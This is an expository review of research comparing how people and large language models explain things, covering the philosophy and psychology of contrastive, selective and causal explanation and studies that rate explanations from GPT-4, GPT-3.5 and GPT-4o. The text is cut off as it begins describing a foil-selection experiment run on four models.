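# Whether language model explanations are contrastive, selective and causal in the way human explanations are

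## What makes an explanation contrastive, selective and causal

In the everyday sense, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Philosophers have long argued over what such an answer must contain, and for more than half a century psychologists have studied which answers people give and accept. Large language models (models, for short), which are computer systems that learn to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, now answer why-questions too. When someone asks why a bridge fell or why a company failed, a model produces a fluent paragraph with a "because" in it, but a paragraph can be fluent without having the structure of a human explanation.

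The computer scientist Tim Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought research on human explanation to people who build AI systems, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and the social sciences. He complained that engineers who wanted their systems to explain decisions relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. There was some evidence for this, as Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed 17 papers on the subject and found only one that based its method on a model from the social sciences.

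Miller summarizes the research on human explanation in a few findings. People explain why one thing happened rather than another, and they name only one or two of many causes. They want a cause and find a statistic alone unsatisfying. They also fit the explanation to the listener, which in practice also affects which causes they name.

### Fact and foil

Miller borrows two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. Speakers usually leave the foil out, and listeners infer it from wording, tone and situation. The foil is often what the asker expected, because people tend to ask why about things that surprise them.

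Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told "because she was hot". This is a good answer if the asker expected her to leave the door shut. It doesn't help if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason to do either. A better answer would be that the air conditioner was broken. And if the asker wonders why Elizabeth got up rather than Michael, the answer needs to say something about Michael, perhaps that he was cold or had his hands full. Elizabeth does the same thing for the same reasons in every version, but the right answer depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind.

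Under Lipton's difference condition, a good explanation of why P rather than Q cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning the case in which Q failed to come about. Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates this with two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith develops paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis. If only Smith had syphilis, it explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but does not explain why Smith developed it and Jones did not.

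Lipton arrived at the difference condition partly by criticising a rival account from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the explainer must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lewis's example was his own visit to Monash University in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton replied by imagining that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The difference condition correctly rules out this explanation, because it lets the Monash invitation explain the choice only if Oxford had not invited him.

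Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. It works well when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients or two invitations. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, the rise in temperature made the difference, but there is no second thermometer to compare. The example of Elizabeth and the shut door has the same problem. Lipton suggests that people would ideally compare a thing with itself in a world where the event did not happen, and that the second patient or the second university stands in for this comparison, which nobody can observe. He also leaves open what counts as a counterpart, and what to do when fact and foil differ in several ways. The condition is still quite useful for judging a written explanation, because it rules out any answer that cites only what fact and foil share, even if the answer is true.

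Foils and counterfactuals are commonly confused, and researchers sometimes use "contrastive" for both. A foil is an alternative outcome, while a counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. A counterfactual usually alters a cause, as in "if Elizabeth had not been hot, she would not have opened the door."

Experimental evidence supports the idea that foils guide explanation. In a study Miller reports, Chin-Parker and Cantelon showed people pictures of robots from different categories. People asked to describe a robot listed more features overall, while those asked to explain why a robot belonged to its category focused on the features that set it apart from the others.

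### Why nobody gives the whole cause

The foil removes many causes from consideration. In an example Lipton borrows, a peasant might blame a famine in India on drought, while a World Health Organization official might blame the government's failure to store food. The peasant is explaining why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the official is explaining why it struck India rather than other countries. Even with the foil fixed, more causes remain than anyone could list.

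Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. No one could give all of it, because causal histories are "infinite or merely enormous". His example is a car crash involving an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, which are also causes of the crash, and so on back to the birth of the driver's grandmother. The chains are also dense, because there is always a further stage between events such as the swerve and the skid. People who blame the tyre, the drink or the driver's upbringing do not contradict one another, but disagree about which part of the history matters for the purpose at hand.

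Abnormality is the best-studied influence on which causes people select. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave people a story about a man who dies when a truck hits his car. The story is only a few paragraphs long but contains a causal chain of more than 20 events. In one version, the man had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view; in another, he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "if only". They changed the route more often in the version where it was unusual, and the departure time more often in the version where he left early. They did not simply pick the least probable event in the story, so abnormality here is not the same as low probability.

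Hilton and Slugoski turned this tendency into a theory of explanation. Their example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but only the seals explain it, because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are unusual. An event can also be abnormal because it breaks a rule about how people should behave. In a scenario McCloy and Byrne used in experiments, a man on a journey makes stops to visit his parents, buy a newspaper and get a burger. Participants were more likely to name a stop as a cause if they thought it was inappropriate, such as the one for the burger.

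Norms of this kind also help explain why people cite some absences as causes and not others. In an example from *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, the milk goes off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, and the milk would have kept if she had. Nobody accepts the Queen's failure as an explanation, presumably because nobody expected her to deal with the milk. Psychologists have since built formal models that predict how strongly a broken norm leads people to choose one cause over another.

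Intention also matters, sometimes more than abnormality. Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road and varied whether the water came from someone spraying it on purpose, someone spilling it by mistake, or a storm. People rated the deliberate act as the best explanation, then the mistake, then the storm. They also prefer an intention to a more immediate cause that resulted from it. If a man dies from poison in his dinner, people explain his death by the poison, but if they learn that someone put it there to kill him, they cite that act instead.

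The evidence is thinner for recency, the idea that people prefer the later of two causes. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram asked people to play a teacher choosing exam questions. Those told that the students had already studied chose easier questions than those told that the students had yet to study, as if the later act would attract more of the blame. This is a rather indirect measure of which cause people would name. In Hilton's experiments, when an earlier and a later cause were of the same type (both natural events, for example), people showed little preference for the later one.

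The last influence is the listener. Hilton argued that explaining something to someone is a form of conversation, so it follows the rules of cooperative conversation set out by the philosopher Paul Grice. These include being relevant and giving no more information than the occasion requires. An explainer who follows these rules leaves out what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, a youth charged with assault after a school fight. Each participant had to explain the assault to a partner who supposedly knew either about George or about the circumstances of the fight. Participants named the abnormal factor that they believed their partner didn't know about. This gives a second reason for leaving out oxygen in the Challenger case, which is that the listener takes it for granted.

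### Why a cause satisfies more than a statistic

In most of this literature, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. People seem to think this way. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of participants who watched two balls collide and then judged whether one had made the other go through a gate. The participants' eyes followed the path the other ball would have taken if the two had not collided.

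A statistic gives no information about causes. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam. The teacher replies that most students got around 50%, which is true and makes her mark unsurprising but will not satisfy her. It would help to add why most students did badly, and it would help most to say what was wrong with her own answers. Lipton's condition suggests that the class average fails to explain her mark because it is the same for every student, so it cannot explain why she scored lower than a classmate who got 70%. People also look for explanations partly to predict and control what happens next, and the average gives her nothing to change.

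A statistic can explain an outcome when it describes something that helped cause it. Josephson and Josephson imagine a bag in which every ball is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor explanation of why a particular ball is red, since the ball is red because somebody painted it. It is a good explanation of why a red ball came out of the bag, since the bag's contents caused that result.

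Much of the case rests on these examples, which are arguments rather than data. Experiments by Prasada and Dillingham come closest to a direct test. A queen bee has a stinger because of the kind of animal she is. Almost every domesticated queen also has a painted mark, because beekeepers put one there. Both features are statistically associated with being a queen. But people found a thing's kind a much better explanation for features like the stinger than for features like the painted mark, so a reliable association was not enough to make an explanation good.

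People care whether an explanation is true, but they do not always prefer the most probable cause. Oxygen was certainly a cause of the Challenger explosion, while the seals were only a probable one, yet people prefer the explanation that cites the seals. They also tend to prefer explanations that name few causes, even when these are less probable.

A causal explanation can also cite a purpose. If someone asks why a pen contains ink, one answer is that a person filled it, and another is that pens are for writing. Most psychologists treat the second answer as causal in a broad sense, because a goal helps bring about the actions that serve it.

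### How firm the human benchmark is

The claim that people select causes has no serious rival, but researchers have not agreed on how much weight each selection criterion carries. Experiments have compared some pairings of abnormal events, intentional acts and recent events, but they have not produced a general rule for which one people select. Much of the evidence comes from vignettes, short stories that researchers write for an experiment, varying one or two details between versions. Participants in these studies often rate or complete explanations rather than write their own.

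Whether every why-question has a foil is disputed. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions are only about the plain fact, and that people typically ask them out of curiosity about how something fits into the world. In their view, a good answer to such a question traces an unbroken chain of causes. A long answer would therefore not mean that the explanation had failed to be contrastive.

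People don't always want a short list of causes. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a music site song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Participants liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification of them most often. Someone trying to learn how a system works apparently wants a fuller explanation than someone asking an everyday question.

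*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that psychologists have borrowed heavily from philosophy, while philosophers have been more reluctant to use psychologists' findings. The two fields have also worked on somewhat different questions. Lipton's condition began as an account of what makes an answer explanatory, whereas the work on abnormality describes what people do when they explain, so an explanation could meet one standard but not the other.

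*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) has the advantage of using explanations written by ordinary people. The researchers made 14 short animated films of traffic, each with one blue car whose behaviour needed explaining. In one film, the car slows before a corner because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. The researchers asked 54 people to write about seven films each, in response to four prompts. One asked only for a description. The purpose prompt asked why the car "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal". The mechanism prompt asked how the situation had influenced the car, and the counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene that would make the car act differently.

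Another 382 people then rated the 986 usable explanations from the last three prompts, with five to seven raters for each explanation. The researchers averaged ratings of satisfaction, detail and completeness into one measure of quality. Explanations from the purpose and mechanism prompts scored slightly higher than those from the counterfactual prompt, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model. For the film with the blocked view, ratings of the examples from the purpose prompt alone range from 2.06 to 4.8 on a five-point scale, so how well a person wrote mattered far more than which prompt they answered. Whatever the prompt, the more an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions, the better people rated it, and this predicted quality better than any other feature in the study. It made no difference whether the writers had been told that the car drove itself.

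The purpose prompt was itself contrastive, since it asked why the car did these things over others, so this result is not evidence against contrast. The counterfactual prompt asked people to redesign the scene rather than explain why the car acted as it did. The result does count against the assumption that a good contrastive explanation has to take the form "if this had been different, that would have happened". Earlier studies had favoured that form. Celar and Byrne, for instance, found that people preferred "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" to a plain causal statement. But the system in that study applied a simple rule about blood alcohol, and Gyevnar and colleagues suspect that people start explaining a system by its goals once it is complex enough to look like an agent.

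The driving study also fits badly with a strict reading of selectivity, because raters preferred longer explanations and explanations that named more causes. All the participants lived in the United States and driving is familiar to nearly everyone, so the preference may not hold for people elsewhere or for less familiar topics.

### How a model learns to explain

One reason to expect language models to explain things as people do is that they are trained to predict text that people wrote. Developers start with a neural network, in effect a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Given a passage of text, the network computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A training procedure then changes the numbers slightly to make the word the author actually wrote more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a base model, which can continue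 almost any text plausibly.

Much of the text that language models are trained on consists of people explaining things. Accounts of the Challenger disaster discuss the seals and hardly ever mention oxygen. A model that gave "oxygen" a high probability after "the shuttle exploded because" would predict badly, and training would correct it. If human writers prefer to cite abnormal causes, that preference is a pattern in the text, and a model that predicts the text well will reproduce it without anyone having to program it in.

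A base model does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further into a fine-tuned model. They train it on examples of good answers to instructions. They also collect judgements, often from human raters, about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Many recent models go through another stage, in which they write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain-of-thought, and training rewards correct final answers to mathematics or programming problems.

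These later stages could make a model's explanations more or less like human ones. Human raters may reward the explanations that people find natural. But if they share the preferences of the participants who judged the driving explanations, they will reward long explanations with many causes, and the fine-tuned model will list more causes than a speaker would in conversation. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems has no obvious effect on which cause of a fire the model mentions.

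Some training text, such as textbooks and accident reports, lists causes at length, and plenty of it treats a correlation as a cause. People also usually know something about the person they are explaining to, while a model may have only the written question, without a tone of voice to indicate the foil. It is therefore reasonable to expect models to explain things roughly as people do, but only experiments can show where they do. Researchers dispute whether models copy a habit of speech or work out what caused what, and even a close match with human explanations would not settle this.

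### Explaining an event and explaining one's own output

The examples so far have been about events in the world, such as crashes, famines and spoiled milk, but people also ask models to explain their own answers. A user might have a model sort film reviews into positive and negative, then ask why it called a particular review negative. The model's reply is a self-explanation. It may look exactly like an explanation of an event, and be just as contrastive and selective, but it has to be true of how the model reached its answer.

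A reader can check a model's explanation of the milk against the facts, or against the story if a researcher made the facts up. But a model's explanation of its own verdict on a review is about the calculations that produced the verdict. Suppose the explanation for a negative verdict is that the reviewer called the film "tedious". That is a sensible reason, and a person might well give it, but the word may not have affected the model's verdict. One way to find out is to remove the word and run the model again.

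Miller mostly had simpler systems in mind. His running example is an imaginary program that identifies small animals from a table of features. When a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. This is a good example of a contrastive explanation, and it must also be accurate if the program looks up its answer in the same table it used for the label. Miller therefore assumes that a system explaining its own decision can report the causes with certainty, whereas a person explaining somebody else's behaviour has to infer them.

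A language model's explanation of its own decision is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached it. The model writes the explanation as it writes any other text, one likely word after another, without looking up a stored list of reasons. Its training text includes many examples of the reasons people give for calling a film bad, but none of them describes the model's own calculations. The explanation may be closer to what Miller, following Biran and Cotton, calls a justification, which is an account of why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it.

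## How GPT-4 explains its answers to everyday instructions

In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) ran an early test of whether models explain things as people do, using GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They expected a model trained on so much human explanation to pick up its common properties. They chose properties that other researchers had criticised as unsuitable for explaining a model's decisions: people leave out causes, rely on personal taste, add examples that play no part in the reasoning, and sometimes argue convincingly for a wrong answer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

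### Two hundred instructions and three raters

The instructions came from Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. A model wrote the instructions, and GPT-4 wrote the answers. Kunz and Kuhlmann went through the dataset in random order and kept the instructions whose answers they thought could benefit from an explanation. They threw out unclear requests, creative writing tasks and questions about very simple facts, such as who wrote *Harry Potter*. They discarded 500 instructions to get the 200 they wanted.

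Three expert raters on language models read each instruction with GPT-4's answer. They said whether the answer contained an explanation, and whether they would explain their own answer if a friend asked them the same thing. If the answer contained an explanation, they also marked yes or no for whether it listed contributing factors, whether it included subjective or biased criteria, whether it included illustrative elements such as examples, and whether it was misleading. The study used the question about contributing factors to measure selectivity.

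An earlier version of the questionnaire included a question about whether the explanation took commonsense knowledge for granted. It would have tested for the human habit of leaving out what the listener already knows, but Kunz and Kuhlmann dropped it because the raters disagreed too much. In one answer, GPT-4 explained that atoms of the same element can differ in mass because they can have different numbers of neutrons. Two raters thought this relied on the unstated fact that neutrons have mass. The third thought it needed no further explanation, since a reader would either know that fact or work it out from the text.

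### How often GPT-4 explained itself

On average, the raters found an explanation in 64.3% of the answers and said they would have explained 62.5% themselves. They differed widely on the second figure, with one saying they would have explained half of the answers and another 74.5%. Because GPT-4 and a rater could explain similar shares of the answers but choose different ones, Kunz and Kuhlmann calculated how closely GPT-4's choices matched each rater's. They used Matthews's correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no variables, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The results were 0.58, 0.48 and 0.70. With both rates near 63%, a coefficient of 0.58 means that GPT-4 and the rater made the same choice for about four instructions in five.

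The match varied by task type. The table counts an answer if at least two of the three raters said yes, and gives average length in tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes).

| Type of instruction | Number | GPT-4 explained | Raters would explain | Listed contributing factors | Illustrative elements | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lists | 92 | 80 | 78 | 64 | 63 | 168 |
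| Classification | 29 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 24 |
| Programming | 27 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 110 |
| Mathematics | 26 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 77 |
| Grammar | 19 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| All, including 7 others | 200 | 137 | 125 | 79 | 86 | 113 |

GPT-4 explained its answers to mathematics and programming problems noticeably more often than the raters would have. It usually showed its working, even though someone who asks for help with a sum may only want the result.

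Kunz and Kuhlmann report 61 selective explanations and 58 with illustrative elements in the text of both the preprint and the published version, but their results table has 79 and 86. The table is more credible because its rows are consistent with its total, and it has 64 selective explanations for facts and lists alone, which is already more than 61. The better figure for selectivity is 79 of 137, or 58%. Kunz and Kuhlmann also call selectivity the most common property, but illustrative elements are more common in the table.

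Subjective explanations were rare. The only one in the table cites "immense personal satisfaction" as an advantage of learning to code. Kunz and Kuhlmann believe that OpenAI's fine-tuning suppressed subjectivity, since developers discourage bias in their models. If they are right, fine-tuning made GPT-4's explanations less like human ones in this respect.

The table records no misleading explanations, which is almost certainly an undercount. One instruction asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that would find words with three consonants and one vowel. GPT-4's pattern found only words in which the three consonants come first, yet its explanation listed "milk", "help" and "desk" as matches. Only one rater noticed the mistake, although the other two agreed once they knew about it. Alpaca's instructions are also likely to be easy for a model, because a model wrote them.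 When Kunz and Kuhlmann tried a sum with less common numbers, 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, GPT-4 answered 0.8117 instead of about 0.742. Its explanation wrongly put the sum of the two fractions at 0.7117, then wrongly claimed that adding 0.54 gave 0.8117.

### Whether the raters measured selectivity

Kunz and Kuhlmann define selectivity much as Miller does, as picking the one or two causes most worth mentioning. Their example is the claim that eating less beef helps combat climate change. Most people would accept an explanation that mentions methane from cattle. Land use and deforestation would also be reasonable to mention, but nobody would bring up the electricity that powers cattle fences.

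The instructions told raters to say yes if an explanation listed reasons that contribute to the truth of the answer, even if the list was incomplete. An answer about beef that named methane, deforestation and the electric fences would have passed. The most selective answer, which named only methane, might have failed if a rater thought that one factor was not a list. The 58% therefore shows that GPT-4 often gave reasons, but not that it chose them as a person would.

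One instruction asked GPT-4 to identify three people who made significant contributions to robotics. It chose Masahiro Mori, Rodney Brooks and Cynthia Breazeal, and gave a few achievements for each, such as Mori's idea of the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. All three raters counted this explanation as selective. Kunz and Kuhlmann reason that GPT-4 had set priorities, because each person must have achieved more than it listed. That is true, but any short biography leaves things out. The achievements are also reasons for putting someone on a list, whereas the research on causal selection is about which causes of an event people name. Many of the 92 instructions in this category similarly asked for facts or suggestions, and the category supplied most of the selective explanations.

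The study also has no human explanations to compare with GPT-4's. The raters only said whether they would have explained an answer, and reading what GPT-4 had written first may have influenced them. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that this does not measure what people do, and suggest giving people the same questions and rating their answers in the same way. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 58% is high or low for a human writer.

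The raters also did not judge whether explanations were contrastive. This would have been easy for some of the instructions, such as deciding whether a sentence is true or false, where the foil is the other answer.

The study is still useful as a record of how a widely used model explained its answers in 2023. Developers also trained other models on Alpaca, so those models probably learned to explain their answers as GPT-4 did.

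### Contrast and unnecessary information

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) directly compares explanations written by people with explanations written by GPT-3.5, a predecessor of GPT-4. Five people rated each of the 3,500 explanations, which justified answers to multiple-choice questions. Among other things, the raters judged whether the explanation clearly showed the difference between the possible answers and whether it contained anything unnecessary.

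The questions came from BCOPA, in which each question has an event and two possible causes or effects, and CommonsenseQA, which contains general questions with five possible answers. For each collection, the researchers had one set of human explanations designed to be contrastive and another that was not.

| Questions | Writer | Contrastive | Unnecessary information | Overall quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
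| CommonsenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 1% | 4% | 3.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | People, ordinary set | 1% | 41% | 1.89 |
| CommonsenseQA | People, contrastive set | 96% | 11% | 3.05 |
| BCOPA | GPT-3.5 | 95% | 0% | 4.21 |
| BCOPA | People, ordinary set | 2% | 33% | 2.38 |
| BCOPA | People, contrastive set | 95% | 1% | 4.32 |

GPT-3.5 almost never contrasted the answers when there were five options, but almost always did when there were two. The number of options may be the reason, since dismissing four alternatives takes much more text than dismissing one, but the wording of the prompts may also have mattered. People contrasted the answers when the researchers wanted them to and hardly ever otherwise. However, the ordinary sets of human explanations make people look worse than they are. The CommonsenseQA set is notoriously uninformative, and for BCOPA the researchers deliberately included the lowest-rated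 explanations along with the highest-rated ones.

The raters also used a stricter standard of contrast than Lipton's. One BCOPA question asks whether vehicles travelled slowly because it was foggy or because it was cloudy. A person explained that drivers cannot see far in fog. This meets Lipton's difference condition, because clouds overhead do not have that effect. The raters still marked it as not contrastive, presumably because it does not mention clouds. They accepted as contrastive an explanation by GPT-3.5 that sleeping pills are a direct cause of waking up "whereas a husband snoring is an indirect cause", which is plainly false but compares the two options explicitly. The ratings for contrast therefore mostly reflect whether the writer mentioned the alternative.

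Contrast had little effect on how good an explanation seemed. When Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from the other ratings, ratings of new information accounted for 58% of the model's predictive power and ratings of contrast for 4%. On CommonsenseQA, people rated GPT-3.5's explanations slightly higher than the contrastive ones written by humans.

Other studies have found that readers like models' explanations. Kunz's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2024), describes a 2022 study in which raters often preferred GPT-3's explanations to human ones, and a 2023 study with a similar result for ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT study, though, the human explanations were more useful as examples for other models, improving the performance of four out of five. Readers can evidently prefer a model's explanation to a human one even when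 the two aren't alike.

### Specificity

The tasks in *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) are closer to everyday why-questions, because each involves something surprising. Each item pairs a photograph with an outcome that does not seem to fit, and the explainer has to supply a story that connects them. In half of the dataset, the photograph looks odd and the outcome is ordinary, as when somebody enjoys banana bread after a picture of blackened bananas. The other half pairs an ordinary photograph, such as one of a backpack on a bench, with an odd outcome, such as the arrest of the backpack's owner.

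The researchers collected model explanations for all 1,015 items. Graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence also wrote explanations for 299 of them. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, rate each explanation from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most specific. Human explanations averaged 2.29 and model explanations 3.46. About 71% of the human explanations scored 1 or 2, compared with 9% of the model explanations. But 8.9% of the human explanations scored 5, compared with 0.3% of the model explanations.

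No human ratings back up these scores, and GPT-4o also invented the scenarios, so it may have favoured explanations close to its own. Brassard and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings correlate well with human judgement for some qualities and poorly for others. The best correlation between any model and the human majority was 0.93 for contrast but only 0.54 for unnecessary information. They did not test specificity.

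Even if the scores are accurate, a specific explanation can be just as selective as a vague one. One student explained the arrest by saying that someone had put illegal drugs in the backpack while its owner was in the restroom. This explanation is quite specific, but it names a single deliberate act, the kind of cause people tend to pick. A vague explanation could easily name more causes.

### Coverage

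People explain the same thing in different ways, and *LITEX* (2025) examines how much of this variety models reproduce. It uses 1,002 pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair has three human explanations of the correct verdict, and the paper sorts these into eight kinds of reasoning, such as from word meanings or from social norms. For 61% of the pairs, the explanations included more than one kind.

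The researchers then gave models each pair with its verdict and asked for several explanations. To compare these with the human explanations, they turned every explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and plotted each one as a point in two dimensions. They drew the smallest convex shape containing all the model's points and checked which human explanations fell inside it.

GPT-4o's boundary enclosed all the human explanations for 1.9% of the pairs, and at least one for 21.6%. DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B, two models from other developers, did about as badly. The overlap between the human and GPT-4o regions averaged 16.5% of the human region but only 5.7% of GPT-4o's. This suggests that GPT-4o's explanations were at least as spread out as the human ones, but mostly in a different part of the map, so repetition probably doesn't explain the poor results.

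In one pair, a person is standing outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the question is whether the person is near the coconuts. One human explanation is that being with a pile of coconuts implies being near it. GPT-4o argued from what the sentence leaves out, writing that nothing indicated any significant distance between the person and the coconuts. Both explanations support the right answer.

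Coverage improved much more when the researchers described the eight kinds of reasoning to the models and gave an example of each. The region covered by GPT-4o's explanations then enclosed all the human explanations for 10.7% of the pairs and at least one for 56.1%. The overlap still made up only 5.6% of GPT-4o's region, so it seems to have captured more human explanations because its own were more varied, not because a larger share of them resembled human ones. These percentages are rough, because the mapping method preserves which points are neighbours better than the distances between them, and three explanations are a small sample of what people might say. The explanations also justify a verdict about two sentences and need not mention a cause.

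### Length

In the study by Son and colleagues, whether models or people wrote longer explanations depended on the kind of photograph. Models wrote more about ordinary photographs with odd outcomes, averaging 44.5 tokens against 16.3 for people. People wrote more about odd photographs with ordinary outcomes, averaging 32.0 tokens against 25.1 for models. Models and people differed more consistently in how much their explanations varied in length. For the odd photographs, the standard deviation was 38.5 tokens for people and 4.4 for models, so the models' explanations were all nearly the same length, while people's ranged from a few words to a long paragraph. Some of this variation must come from having 26 human writers with different habits, and the researchers do not separate it from variation within one person's explanations.

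Readers' responses may give developers a reason to avoid very short explanations. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada tested explanations in Japanese for a task in which people chose a route. People accepted the AI's suggestions more often with explanations of 300 or 1,000 characters than with explanations of 50. In a separate experiment, 300 characters worked no better than 100, so extra length may stop helping quite early. The experiments varied total length, so they don't show whether people wanted more reasons or more detail about the same reason.

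## Guessing the contrast a why-question leaves unsaid

To give a contrastive answer, an explainer has to know which foil the asker has in mind, but askers seldom mention it. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) illustrates the problem with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly answered "because that's where the money is" when someone asked him why he robbed banks. The asker wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

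The story is older than this study and probably false. According to Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a priest asks the question in the philosopher Garfinkel's version. This makes the foil easy to guess, since a priest would presumably want to know why Sutton didn't make an honest living. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that Sutton denied the remark in his second book and that a journalist probably made it up. In *Where the Money Was*, which Mikkelson quotes in an article for the fact-checking site Snopes, Sutton wrote that he robbed banks "because I enjoyed it", which is an answer to the priest's question.

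People who hear the story notice that Sutton answered the wrong question, although nobody in it states a foil. They can infer Sutton's foil from his answer, because the money in banks explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. They have much less to go on when they guess the asker's foil. Besch and Gerstenberg wanted to find out how people make that guess, and whether language models make it the same way.

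People might choose as the contrast whatever they would have expected before the event, since surprise often prompts a why-question. Earlier research found that people consider an imagined world more plausible when it resembles the real one, so they might instead choose the alternative most similar to what happened. Or they might consider what could have happened instead, now that they know what did. Besch and Gerstenberg call this hindsight expectation, and they predicted that it would matter most.

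### Fifteen stories and four questions

The researchers wrote five scenarios with three versions each, which makes 15 vignettes. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The versions differ in the circumstances:

- Only Frank wants cooler air. Turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening the window, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside.
- Only Frank wants cooler air. Opening the window would work better than the air conditioning, and the air inside is hotter.
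- Sally and Frank both want cooler air. The air conditioning would work better, and the air inside is hotter.

Each version has the same three alternatives: Frank opens the window, Sally does not open it, or Sally turns on the air conditioning. In the other scenarios, the alternatives could also differ from the event in how someone acted or what they acted on.

The researchers recruited 200 adults in the United States and assigned each to one of four conditions. Everyone read all 15 vignettes and chose one alternative for each.

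| Condition | Participants | Knew that Sally opened the window | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil selection | 51 | Yes | What did the questioner mean? |
| Prior expectation | 49 | No | What do you think could happen next? |
| Closeness | 48 | Yes | What do you think is closest to what happened? |
| Hindsight expectation | 52 | Yes | What do you think could have happened instead? |

In the foil selection condition, the alternatives were full questions, such as "Why did Sally open the window instead of turning on the air conditioning?" The researchers told these participants to assume that the asker knew as much about the story as they did.

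### What people thought the asker meant

The 15 vignettes had three alternatives each, 45 in all. For each alternative, Besch and Gerstenberg calculated the percentage of people who chose it in each condition. They then tested how well the percentages from the other conditions predicted those for foil selection. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in foil choices that a predictor accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

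Hindsight expectation had an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.37 for closeness and 0.33 for prior expectation. Using all three together raised it only to 0.72, so closeness and prior expectation added little. Answers about what could happen next and what could have happened instead had a correlation of 0.86, which is too high for the combined analysis to separate their effects cleanly. The negative coefficient for prior expectation in that analysis therefore probably doesn't mean that people avoid foils they would have expected.

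A second analysis used the answers from each condition to forecast individual choices in the foil selection condition. The researchers compared each forecast with a baseline that gave each of the three alternatives an equal chance. Hindsight expectation beat the baseline easily, and closeness beat it by less. Prior expectation did worse than the baseline, even though its correlation with foil selection was 0.58.

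Besch and Gerstenberg explain that hindsight helps because the listener can infer something about a person's motives from what she did, which changes which alternative seems worth asking about. They use a version of Sally's story in which only Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better. Before anything happens, Frank seems more likely to act, and Sally may well do nothing. Once Sally opens the window, she must have had a reason, so perhaps she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour. Her doing nothing and Frank's acting in her place now seem less relevant as alternatives. Her choice of method is still puzzling, so the asker probably wants to know why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

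This account fits the results, but the experiment may exaggerate the advantage of hindsight. The hindsight question asked what could have happened "instead", and the foil selection alternatives used the same word. Participants in both conditions also knew the outcome, so the two tasks may agree partly because they are almost the same. The alternatives also overlap, since Sally does not open the window if Frank opens it or if she turns on the air conditioning. This makes "Sally does not open the window" the safest prediction about what happens next, whatever contrast an asker would later have in mind.

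Nobody in the study asked why Sally opened the window, so participants had no true foil to identify. The results show which foil people attribute to an asker, but not how often they guess correctly.

### What the models chose

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes, questions and alternatives to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral and Qwen have about 7 billion parameters each, and Llama has 70 billion. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. They had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers collected 50 answers to each question from each model, without showing the model its earlier answers.

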